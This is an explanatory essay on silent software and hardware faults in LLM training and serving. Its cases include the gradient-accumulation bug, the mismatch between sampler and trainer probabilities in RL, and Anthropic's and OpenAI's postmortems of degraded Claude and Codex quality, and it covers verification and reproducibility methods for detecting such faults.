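The two formulas agree when every part has the same number of tokens, so a test using texts of equal length would pass. The fault requires only accumulation and unequal lengths, so testing every pair of settings would have caught it if the testers had included text length as a setting. Unsloth said the bug also affected pretraining, but it would do little harm there if developers packed their text into blocks of equal length, as they often do. Training on conversations is more likely to be affected because they vary widely in length.

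*PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, an account by one of the engineers who fixed the bug, adds that distributed training needs the same correction. The same error occurs if each chip averages the loss over its own tokens and the software then averages those results across chips.

A gradient accumulation error in Hugging Face's widely used library went unnoticed in practice, although anyone could have seen it by comparing the loss with accumulation on and off. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes this difference in loss and traces it to the library's default loss function. If Plushcap's summary of Unsloth's post is right, someone first identified the problem in 2021, and it persisted for about three more years.

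Other software bugs leave the loss curve looking normal. *TTrace* (2025) describes a buggy distributed run whose loss stays close to a correct run's for many steps. BLOOM-176B, an open language model trained in 2022 by a research collaboration that Hugging Face organized, had a similar bug. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe it in *Training with Confidence* (2025), which introduced the checking tool TrainCheck. The training software limited the size of weight updates inconsistently across GPUs, so copies of some weights that should have stayed identical drifted apart without a visible effect on the loss.

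The measurements in use did not detect the BLOOM fault. A simple test could have caught it by comparing weights that were supposed to be equal, much as Elsen and colleagues did with their checksums.

### Two probabilities for one token

In reinforcement learning, the sampler and the trainer often assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences to compiled code, the order of additions and number precision. It defines a ratio for each token:

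kₜ = pₜ / qₜ

Here pₜ is the trainer's probability for token t, and qₜ is the sampler's.

The ratio matters because the basic training method assumes the attempts came from the trainer's own probabilities. Suppose the sampler chooses a first word 60% of the time, and the trainer would choose it 50% of the time. That word then appears in training 1.2 times as often as it should. Multiplying the word's weight in the update by k = 0.5/0.6 corrects this, since 0.6 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.5.

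Correcting a whole answer is harder, because each token depends on the ones before it and the ratios multiply. If every ratio were 1.001, an answer of 2,000 tokens would have a combined ratio of

1.001²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7.4

A discrepancy of a tenth of a percent per token would make the whole answer count more than seven times as much if every ratio were 1.001, or about a seventh as much if every ratio were 0.999.

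Real discrepancies usually go in both directions and largely cancel. If each ratio were 0.1% too high or too low at random, the combined ratio would typically be within about 4.5% of 1, because the combined error grows with the square root of the length (0.001 × √2000 ≈ 0.045). Errors that are consistently in the same direction are more dangerous, as is a single very large error.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and compared the probabilities that the training and inference programs gave each token in every batch. The average difference was small, so an engineer who monitored only the average would have seen nothing wrong. But the largest difference could reach 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

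*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and audio, found that a single token can ruin an answer if the sampler and the trainer give it very different probabilities. The sampler might give it a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gives it 0.01, even though the two differ by only about 0.001 on the other tokens in the answer. More of these tokens coincided with larger corrections and a sharp rise in the randomness of the model's choices. This correlation alone does not show which caused which, but filtering out data where the two probabilities differed too much kept training stable, while other approaches only delayed the instability by a few steps.

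The token-selection code can cause errors in a consistent direction. Suppose the sampler discards unlikely tokens that together hold 10% of the probability, and scales up the rest to compensate. A token that had a probability of 0.45 now has a probability of 0.50. If the sampler still reports 0.45 and the trainer also calculates 0.45, their ratio is 1 and the software applies no correction. The true ratio is 0.9, but the mismatch doesn't appear in the measurement meant to detect it.

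*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects causes and remedies, including these:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The trainer cuts the text into different tokens from the ones the sampler chose | Send the trainer the token numbers instead of the text |
| The sampler reports probabilities from before it discarded unlikely tokens | Report the probabilities it actually used |
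| The sampler has older weights than the trainer | Weight attempts by the ratio between the two versions, or take smaller steps |
| The two programs round low-precision numbers differently | Make their rounding errors match |

The first two remedies remove a plain mistake, while the last two make the mismatch smaller or less harmful without eliminating it. Many methods also correct each token separately, which leaves an error in how often the preceding text occurs. Correcting the whole answer at once would fix that in principle, but a few answers with very large ratios could then dominate the update.

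The measurements in use mostly don't show the mismatch between the trainer's probabilities and the sampler's. A better measurement would take little extra computation, because the trainer already calculates its own probabilities and the software could record the largest difference as well as the average. This would not expose a sampler that misreports its probabilities, so engineers would have to check the token-selection code separately.

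### Why the loss still falls

Training corrects its own mistakes to some extent, which makes a run robust and its faults hard to see. A model with a single weight w shows how. Let its loss be w²/2, so that the best value of w is 0 and the correction at each step is proportional to w. With a step size η, the update is

new w = w − ηw = (1 − η)w

If a fault adds an error e at one step, each later step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, only about 0.5% of the error remains after 50 steps.

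Now suppose that a fault adds the same error b to every correction:

new w = w − η(w + b)

The weight settles at −b, and the loss at b²/2. If b = 0.1 and the run starts at w = 10, the loss falls from 50 to 0.005. The loss curve looks like that of a successful run, even though the fault is present at every step.

Many settings of a large model's weights give almost the same loss, so training doesn't return the weights to the path they would have taken without the error. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that the weights drifted apart while the losses stayed close. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a run by up to 10% each. The loss differed by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

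This is partly good news because a model that predicts text equally well may be equally good. But the loss is an average over many tokens. If one token in 10,000 involves some rare behavior, and a fault doubles the loss on those tokens from 1 to 2, the average rises by only 0.0001. The multiple-choice tests that Ma and colleagues used would probably miss such a change too.

A faulty grader in reinforcement learning can make this worse because the fault raises the model's score, which is the usual measure of progress.

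### Single faults or system accidents

Most of these cases are single faults that nobody monitored for properly. The gradient-accumulation bug was an error in one formula, and the BLOOM bug was an inconsistency that engineers could have caught by comparing copies. Neither bug required an unforeseeable combination of failures.

A defective chip is also a single fault, so any damage it does is a component failure accident, which Perrow thought preventable. Yet engineers find these faults the hardest to detect. The hardware evidence therefore supports Perrow's conclusion that some failures will get past any affordable search, but not his explanation that they arise from several faults interacting, because one rare fault can escape detection on its own.

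Downer's idea of an epistemic accident fits Google's experience better. Engineers had good reasons to believe, wrongly, that a processor either works or stops. They now know what to look for, but the rarest faults are still too expensive to find.

The mismatch between sampler and trainer is closer to an accident of interaction, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, because it can occur without any part failing. It was easy to overlook when engineers tested the two programs separately. Once they compared the outputs, it became an ordinary engineering problem with known remedies.

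The search for a defective GPU comes closest to what Perrow described, because several reasonable actions can hide the fault. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often look for a software bug first and may spend weeks on it. Recording more data can make the errors rarer. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged, and it passed every offline test, but the fault returned a month later. A team could follow procedure when it restarts a failed run, then reboots and tests the suspect machine, and still put a defective GPU back into training. In the ByteDance cases, the known harm was wasted computing and engineers' time. None of these studies traces a released model's behavior to such a sequence.

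## How compiler, routing and caching bugs combined in Claude

Faults in a serving stack can degrade a released model's answers even when the weights are sound. Anthropic has published two accounts of this happening to Claude for weeks at a time. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and the second account covers March and April 2026.

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon Trainium, Nvidia GPU and Google TPU accelerators. Customers can reach it through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The company wants equally good answers everywhere, so engineers have to check every change across all these platforms and configurations.

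In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate bugs.

### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic had configured some servers in preparation for letting Claude Sonnet 4 take in up to a million tokens at once. From August 5, the router mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests to those servers, which gave worse answers.

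On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-text servers. In the worst hour of August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the original share.

The routing was also *sticky*, meaning that once a server had answered a request, the router tended to send the follow-ups to the same server. Suppose a user sends 50 requests in a session and 0.8% of all requests go astray. If the router picked a server afresh each time, the chance of at least one bad answer would be

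1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

If the router chose anew for each request, a third of users would see an occasional bad answer. If it always kept to its first choice, 0.8% of users would get bad answers throughout the session and everyone else would notice nothing. The total number of bad answers is the same in both cases, but users' complaints would be quite different.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message, and some had far more. Misrouting was rare on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

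Engineers deployed a fix on September 4. It took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI, and until September 18 to reach Bedrock.

### Thai characters in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind Claude's API. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

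A token's probability depends exponentially on its score, so a fairly small error in the score can make an unlikely token likely. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores 12 points below the leading one is about 160,000 times less likely to appear. If a fault adds 12 points to its score, the two become equally likely.

This bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. Engineers identified it and undid the change on September 2. They also added a test for unexpected characters to the deployment process.

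### A workaround that hid a compiler bug

The third bug's history goes back further, to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The token-selection code should always choose that token at zero temperature, so the mistake was fairly easy to recognize. The engineers added a workaround for this case.

The cause was a mix of number formats. Claude calculated its token probabilities in bf16, but the part of the TPU that handles such calculations works in fp32. By default, Google's TPU compiler, XLA, can convert some operations to fp32 to save time, so some operations used rounded numbers while others used more precise ones.

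Suppose two tokens have scores of 10.01 and 10.03. Between 8 and 16, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/16, or 0.0625, so it rounds both scores to 10.0:

| | First token | Second token | Which is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **fp32** | 10.01 | 10.03 | The second |
| **bf16** | 10.0 | 10.0 | Neither |

Suppose one operation finds the highest score in fp32 and sets a cutoff of 10.03. If another operation compares the bf16 scores with that cutoff, it discards the second token, whose bf16 score is only 10.0, even though the cutoff came from that token's fp32 score. Anthropic's code was much more complex and sorted tokens across many chips, but it had the same kind of fault. Its operations sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the code dropped the token that should have ranked first.

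By August 11, 2025, engineers had traced the December problem to the compiler setting. XLA was working as intended, so this first problem was not a miscompilation. On August 26 (the postmortem also gives August 25), they deployed new token-selection code that fixed the precision problem. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

They had fixed one of two causes. The token-selection code also used *approximate top-k*, a fast way to find the most probable tokens without an exact search. This method can make mistakes among the least probable tokens on its list, which hardly matters because the code would rarely choose them. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled TPU code returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If it dropped a correct token to which Claude had given a probability of 95%, the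 code had to choose from tokens that shared the remaining 5%.

The same operation worked correctly on ordinary processors. This was a miscompilation, and the December workaround had been hiding it.

The bug was hard to diagnose because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. ByteDance's engineers had similar trouble with defective GPUs that made fewer errors when the engineers recorded more data.

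Anthropic first saw the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. User reports then pointed to Opus 3, and engineers rolled back the change for that model on September 12. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. They also found that exact top-k was no longer much slower than the riskier approximate version, so they switched to exact top-k and standardized some other operations on fp32.

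### Why the investigation took weeks

Anthropic did not catch the bugs in time, despite using benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, manual checks and *canary releases*, in which a small group receives a change before everyone else.

The benchmarks did not show the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes one wrong token but still reaches the right answer, a benchmark that scores only the answer records a success. An evaluation also cannot reveal a routing error if all its requests go to the right servers. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

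A canary release is unlikely to expose a fault that affects 0.8% of requests unless someone examines many answers. The routing error was especially hard to catch this way because the share of requests it affected depended on how traffic flowed across all the servers, which a small trial may not reproduce.

Anthropic's privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

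The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine. Complaints alone are weak evidence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly after release.

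Faults that produce error messages are much easier to find. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an outage on June 16 in which about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models failed. Six minutes after the errors began, the company posted that it was investigating. The outage ended in about two hours, even though the first fix had not worked for Opus 4.8. The routing error lasted a month, even though it affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst.

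Slow responses are also easy to measure. OpenAI has a system that automatically opens an investigation when a performance alert goes off, and it tracked more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months. A company can automatically open investigations into bad answers only if it has a measurement that reliably separates them from good ones.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in product software. The changes did not affect the API.

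The first change was deliberate. Claude Code has an *effort* setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests suggested that medium effort was much faster and only slightly worse, so Anthropic made it the default on March 4 and told users. Users soon reported that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed with the default. The company reversed the change on April 7.

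The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that Claude can see why it made its previous edits. It also caches text to avoid processing it again, but after a long pause the cached text is gone and the model has to reprocess the whole conversation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returned after an hour to a 900,000-token conversation. Reprocessing it used up a significant part of the user's allowance.

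Anthropic's solution was to delete old reasoning once, when the user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. This would reduce the text the model had to process, and new reasoning would then accumulate as usual. Instead, the software deleted old reasoning at every later turn and kept only the latest block. If Claude produced one block per request, it should have had ten blocks by the tenth request after the pause, but it had only one.

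Claude therefore kept working while losing track of why it was doing things. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude Code deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. The change was meant to save computing, but it used more because the deletions made the cache useless for later requests. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unexpectedly fast.

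The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One, limited to Anthropic's staff, affected how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could test the public version and see nothing wrong. They took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

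The triggering condition, which Anthropic called a corner case, was routine for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test that resumed an idle session and checked several later requests would have had a good chance of finding the bug, provided the display experiment was off.

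Later, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the relevant repositories, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, three weeks after the bug reached users. This suggests that a fault can become much easier to foresee as tools improve. But this is only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which code contained it. The account doesn't include a false alarm rate, which would determine whether engineers took such a warning seriously.

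The third change came with Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

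### How far to trust the company's explanation

Many users suspected Anthropic was saving money at their expense, which gave the company a reason to prefer bugs as the explanation. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early replies implied that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes.

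The caching bug is poor evidence of deliberate rationing, since it made each affected session need more computing. The effort setting is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Lowering the default effort left the model unchanged, but the company knew that answers would be slightly worse.

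Some outside evidence fits Anthropic's account. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had begun to edit files sooner, with less research and shallower reasoning. Lower effort and deleted reasoning could each cause this. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure is not comparable to the 3% drop on Anthropic's evaluation, which concerned only the brevity instruction.

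The diagnosis was also less clear at the time than it looked afterwards. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, read five conversations that a user had submitted and ruled out the effort default, because every request had used high effort. Claude had made things up on turns where it did no reasoning. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, which is not among the three causes in the published account. InfoQ also cites a user who claimed that brevity instructions were still present after Anthropic said it had removed them. There may have been more causes than Anthropic listed.

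### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI went through something similar in autumn 2025 with its coding tool, Codex. Complaints had increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how a group of engineers spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. They found no single large cause, but they did find several smaller problems:

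- Some older hardware performed slightly worse on evaluations, so OpenAI removed it.
- When a conversation became too long, Codex asked the model to summarize it and continued from the summary. More sessions were using this feature, and evaluations confirmed that each repetition made results worse.
- A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose could make it switch languages in the middle of an answer. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

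The engineers also compared the exact tokens that different versions of the software had sent to the model over several months. They found two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions and concluded that these did no harm.

To narrow the search, OpenAI removed more than 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn a change on or off, and began removing 80 more. Flags let engineers undo a change quickly, but they also add configurations to test. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers. Six months later, Anthropic promised a milder version of this, with more of its staff using the public version of Claude Code.

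The search missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, reports that OpenAI released a version of Codex on October 1 with a security routine that ran before the main program. The routine deleted settings that tell other programs where to find shared libraries. On some computers, programs launched by Codex could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries and used slow ones without warning. In his test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71 seconds.

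He reported the fault on January 8, 2026. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day and credited him in the release notes. The fault had been present for about 100 days. It cannot explain the first complaints, which came before the affected version, but it may have contributed to later ones. OpenAI's engineers had noticed Codex retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, and attributed this to the model's persistence. Slow libraries could have caused some of those retries, though nobody has shown that they did.

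OpenAI had more trouble of this kind a year later with GPT-6 Astra. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) relays a post in which Tibo, who leads the Codex product, described three faults. Instructions written for earlier models triggered too often. An experiment in managing long conversations made Astra stop early or answer old messages, affecting roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some misconfigured servers gave measurably worse answers. The last two faults resemble Anthropic's caching and routing problems.

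At both companies, several modest faults looked like one general decline, so the pattern isn't peculiar to Anthropic. Users also noticed the problems before internal measurements detected them. These accounts can't show how common such faults are, because the companies investigated after many people had complained, and faults that drew no complaints would not appear.

### Which faults interacted

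Several of Anthropic's faults combined with something else, as failures do in a system accident, but most were also within reach of an ordinary test:

| Fault | Combined with | A test that might have caught it | Days until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong servers** | A load-balancing change | Recording which servers answer short requests | 30 |
| **Improbable tokens** | Nothing known | Searching answers for unexpected characters | 8 |
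| **Wrong top-k results** | The removal of a workaround | Comparing approximate and exact results on TPUs | 9 for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 |
| **Lower effort** | Nothing known | A trial with users before changing the default | 34 |
| **Deleted reasoning** | Two experiments that hid it | Resuming an idle session and checking later requests | 15 |
| **Brevity instruction** | Other changes to the instructions | A broader set of evaluations | 4 |

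(The last column counts from the day the change reached users to the day Anthropic began to deploy the fix or undid the change.)

The top-k bug is the closest to a system accident because it required several events to combine. A workaround for one symptom happened to hide a compiler fault that could cause it. Engineers later found a different cause for the same symptom and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. Their decisions were reasonable given what they knew at the time.

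Even so, the failure was partly foreseeable. Before removing the workaround, the engineers could have asked what else it might be doing, and they could have compared the new code with an exact calculation. That comparison might have exposed the bug, but only with the right batch size and configuration, and adding the checking code might have made the bug disappear.

The routing error fits the theory less well. Nobody expected the load-balancing change to make an existing fault 20 times larger, but counting short requests on the long-text servers would have exposed the fault weeks earlier. The improbable tokens look like a simple component failure. Anthropic foresaw the drawback of lower effort but underestimated it, and it would be strange to call that an accident.

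The three bugs of 2025 overlapped in time, but Anthropic does not report that any of them caused another. They interacted during the investigation by making one another harder to diagnose, as the faults at Three Mile Island had done. The harm therefore continued for longer while engineers looked for one explanation.

Only the first two of the three changes in 2026 were ever active together, which is less overlap than press coverage suggested. InfoQ called all three "overlapping" in its headline, but Anthropic fixed the caching bug on April 10 and did not add the brevity instruction until April 16. Users experienced a single long decline because one problem followed another within days.

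### Whether the safeguards helped

The December workaround is a clear case of masking. It spared users a visible fault for eight months, but it also hid a second fault, so engineers had no reason to look for one. The display experiment accidentally masked the caching bug.

Claude's ability to recover from mistakes also made the bugs harder to detect with benchmarks. A more capable model may therefore make some faults in the software that runs it less harmful but harder to measure.

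Sagan's warning about redundancy does not quite fit these events, because the workaround was not a backup and there is no evidence that reviewers became careless. The Codex security routine is closer to his general point, because in that case a protective measure caused the fault. Code reviews and tests failed to catch the caching bug but did not cause it, and Anthropic would hardly have been better off without them.

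The most useful safeguards were the ability to undo changes and channels for users to report bad answers. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find the 2026 faults. OpenAI improved its feedback command at the start of its investigation so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. User reports also avoid part of the privacy problem, because the user has chosen to share the conversation.

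### How tightly serving is coupled

Within one answer, serving is tightly coupled, because nobody can step in between a bad token and the ones that follow it.

The coupling between users is much looser. One person's bad answer does not normally enter another person's conversation, and the weights stay the same. Engineers can undo a faulty change without restoring a checkpoint, and new requests then work properly. Anthropic undid the misconfiguration behind the improbable tokens on the day it identified the cause. Most of the delay came from working out what was wrong.

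Engineers can undo a change quickly only if it is recent and easy to reverse. The fix to the routing logic took another two weeks to reach every platform. Load balancing also connects server pools that otherwise operate separately, as the August 29 change showed.

Serving is therefore complex but fairly loosely coupled, closer to Perrow's example of a university than to a nuclear plant. The loose coupling helped limit the damage but did not make the faults easier to notice.

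How tightly the system is coupled depends on how people use the answers. A programmer who reads Claude's code can reject it and ask again. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user's warning that in automated work a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later. By then other programs may have used the bad code, and restoring the old version of Claude Code will not repair anything built with it.

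## What testing and verification can detect

Benchmarks missed the Claude faults partly because a rare fault barely changes an average score. If a bug affects a share f of requests and lowers accuracy on them by d, the overall score falls by f × d. Claude's routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it cut accuracy on them by 30 percentage points (an assumption, since Anthropic gave no figure), a benchmark score measured on live traffic would have fallen by 0.24 points.

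To notice a fall that small, engineers need enough answers to rule out chance. Let the old and new versions each answer n questions, with a true accuracy near p. The difference between their scores then varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1.96 standard deviations. For a real fall to cross the threshold 80% of the time, it must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in all:

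fd = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of answers each version needs:

n ≈ 15.7 p(1 − p) / (fd)²

A direct check recognizes the fault on sight. Examples are a search for Thai characters in English answers, or a record of which servers handled short requests. Its chance of meeting the fault at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table compares the two approaches, with p = 0.7 and d = 0.3 for the benchmark and a 95% chance of success for the direct check:

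| Share of requests affected | Benchmark answers per version | Requests for a direct check |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1,400 | 18 |
| 0.8% | 570,000 | 373 |
| 0.01% | 3.7 billion | 30,000 |

Detecting a fault that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many answers with the benchmark, but only ten times as many requests with the direct check. Those requests have to be independent. Claude's routing was sticky, so 373 requests from one session could all have gone to the same healthy server.

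Engineers can make a benchmark more sensitive by choosing tasks that the model nearly always gets right, but where one bad token will make the answer wrong. With p = 0.95 and d = 0.9, detecting the 0.8% fault takes about 14,000 answers instead of 570,000. Anthropic says it has since developed evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably, but gives no details.

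A direct check works only if somebody knows what the fault looks like. Stronger methods don't need this knowledge because they compare a calculation with something it should match.

### Comparison with a trusted reference

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe how Amazon checks the training of newly released models before anyone commits a large cluster to it. The checks cover the *framework*, the shared software that splits a model across chips and trains it, along with the libraries beneath it. Each check compares one stage with a reference that the code under test did not produce:

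- *Data.* The tokens must match those from the model's official formatting rules, and the loss must cover exactly the text the model is supposed to generate.
- *Loading.* The system first fills every weight with an invalid number, so any weight that the loader skips stands out.
- *Exporting.* The run trains for one step with the step size set to zero. The exported weights must then equal the original ones bit for bit.
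- *Updating.* The system recalculates the loss and each weight update at high precision.

A full training step can't match its reference exactly because of rounding. For this check, Amazon runs the model's first few layers through the framework and through the model's own reference code, which runs in fp32 on ordinary processors. It then compares the corrections g from the framework with the corrections g_ref from the reference, separately for each component of the model:

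s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The bars stand for the overall size of a long list of numbers, so s is the relative error. A component fails the test if s is more than four times the rounding noise. The engineers measure this noise by running the same program twice and by running the reference at low precision.

The error was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs without a known defect, and at least 4.35 times in steps that had a known defect and failed. The gap is narrow, and the second figure excludes defects that passed, so a subtler defect could stay below the threshold.

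In September and October 2026, these checks found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, and 32 were silent. Comparisons with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32. Amazon also monitored whole runs to check whether they followed their recipe and trained stably. This check was the first to find 21 problems, but only one of them was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed it.

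Some of the silent problems were severe. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of some of the model's weight matrices. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell as usual. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.2, so the model started out worse than random. Another run stored its weights in bf16 and took very small steps. In a step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old values because the change was too small for the format to record.

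Five silent problems arose when a run resumed from a checkpoint. One framework did not restore a step counter for GLM-5.3-Flash, and the loss after the restart differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

The result of 29 out of 32 is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many problems escaped every check. The team was also evaluating its own system. The method needs an independent reference implementation, and one of the five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had none in the versions tested, so its layers were not evaluated. If the framework runs the reference's own code, a bug in that code affects both sides and the comparison does not reveal it. Small checks also miss faults that appear only in a full run. Nine failures depended on text length, and engineers found all nine by running the whole recipe.

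Engineers can estimate what a test misses by planting faults. *torchtest2* (2026) evaluates testing tools by injecting silent bugs into healthy models and recording which tools detect them. If a tool catches all of 100 planted bugs, its miss rate for bugs of that kind is probably below 3%, because a tool that missed 3% would catch all 100 less than 5% of the time. But people can plant only the kinds of bug they have thought of, which is an example of Downer's point about shared assumptions.

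*TTrace* compares a distributed run with a reference at many intermediate points, which helps locate where the two diverge. It sets its tolerance by changing the reference's input slightly and measuring how much the results change. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) classifies this as empirical evidence, because agreement on the tested inputs does not guarantee agreement on others.

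Benchmarks are a much weaker reference. *AdNanny* (2026), a paper on a model for advertising tasks, describes aligning the training software with a reference implementation operation by operation and then comparing benchmark scores. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the scores were 88.67% and 88.43%. If the comparison used all of the roughly 14,000 questions, the formula above implies that it would reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 points or more, so the alignment of individual operations was probably better evidence.

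### Reproducible inference

Comparisons would be much easier if healthy programs always gave identical results. They often don't, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In bf16, for example:

(1 + 0.003) + 0.003 = 1

1 + (0.003 + 0.003) = 1.0078125

In the first line, each 0.003 is less than half the gap between neighboring numbers, so rounding discards it. The second line adds the two small numbers first, and their sum, 0.006, is large enough for the result to round up.

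A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in 2025, attributes this mainly to changes in the number of requests the server handles together. The software splits its sums differently for small and large batches to keep the chip busy, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server. Engineers often blame the chip's parallel circuits, which may finish in a different order each time, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

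The remedy is code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines prompted an open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature, where the most probable token should always be chosen. With the ordinary software, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the new code, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

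The reproducible software was slower. Producing 1,000 shorter answers with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimizing the code, so engineers could probably reduce the remaining slowdown of about 60%.

Tests need far fewer prompts when a system's output is reproducible. If an update should leave every answer identical, any difference reveals a fault, even if engineers don't know what the fault looks like. They need only enough prompts to meet it once. For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, 373 prompts give a 95% chance of doing so, and the test will detect the fault if it changes the output. But many updates save time by changing the order of additions, which can change the output even when nothing is wrong. Different chips or software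 versions may also produce slightly different results, so Anthropic could not require identical output from its Trainium, GPU and TPU servers. Repeating a test also won't expose a bug in a reproducible program, because the program gives the same wrong answer every time.

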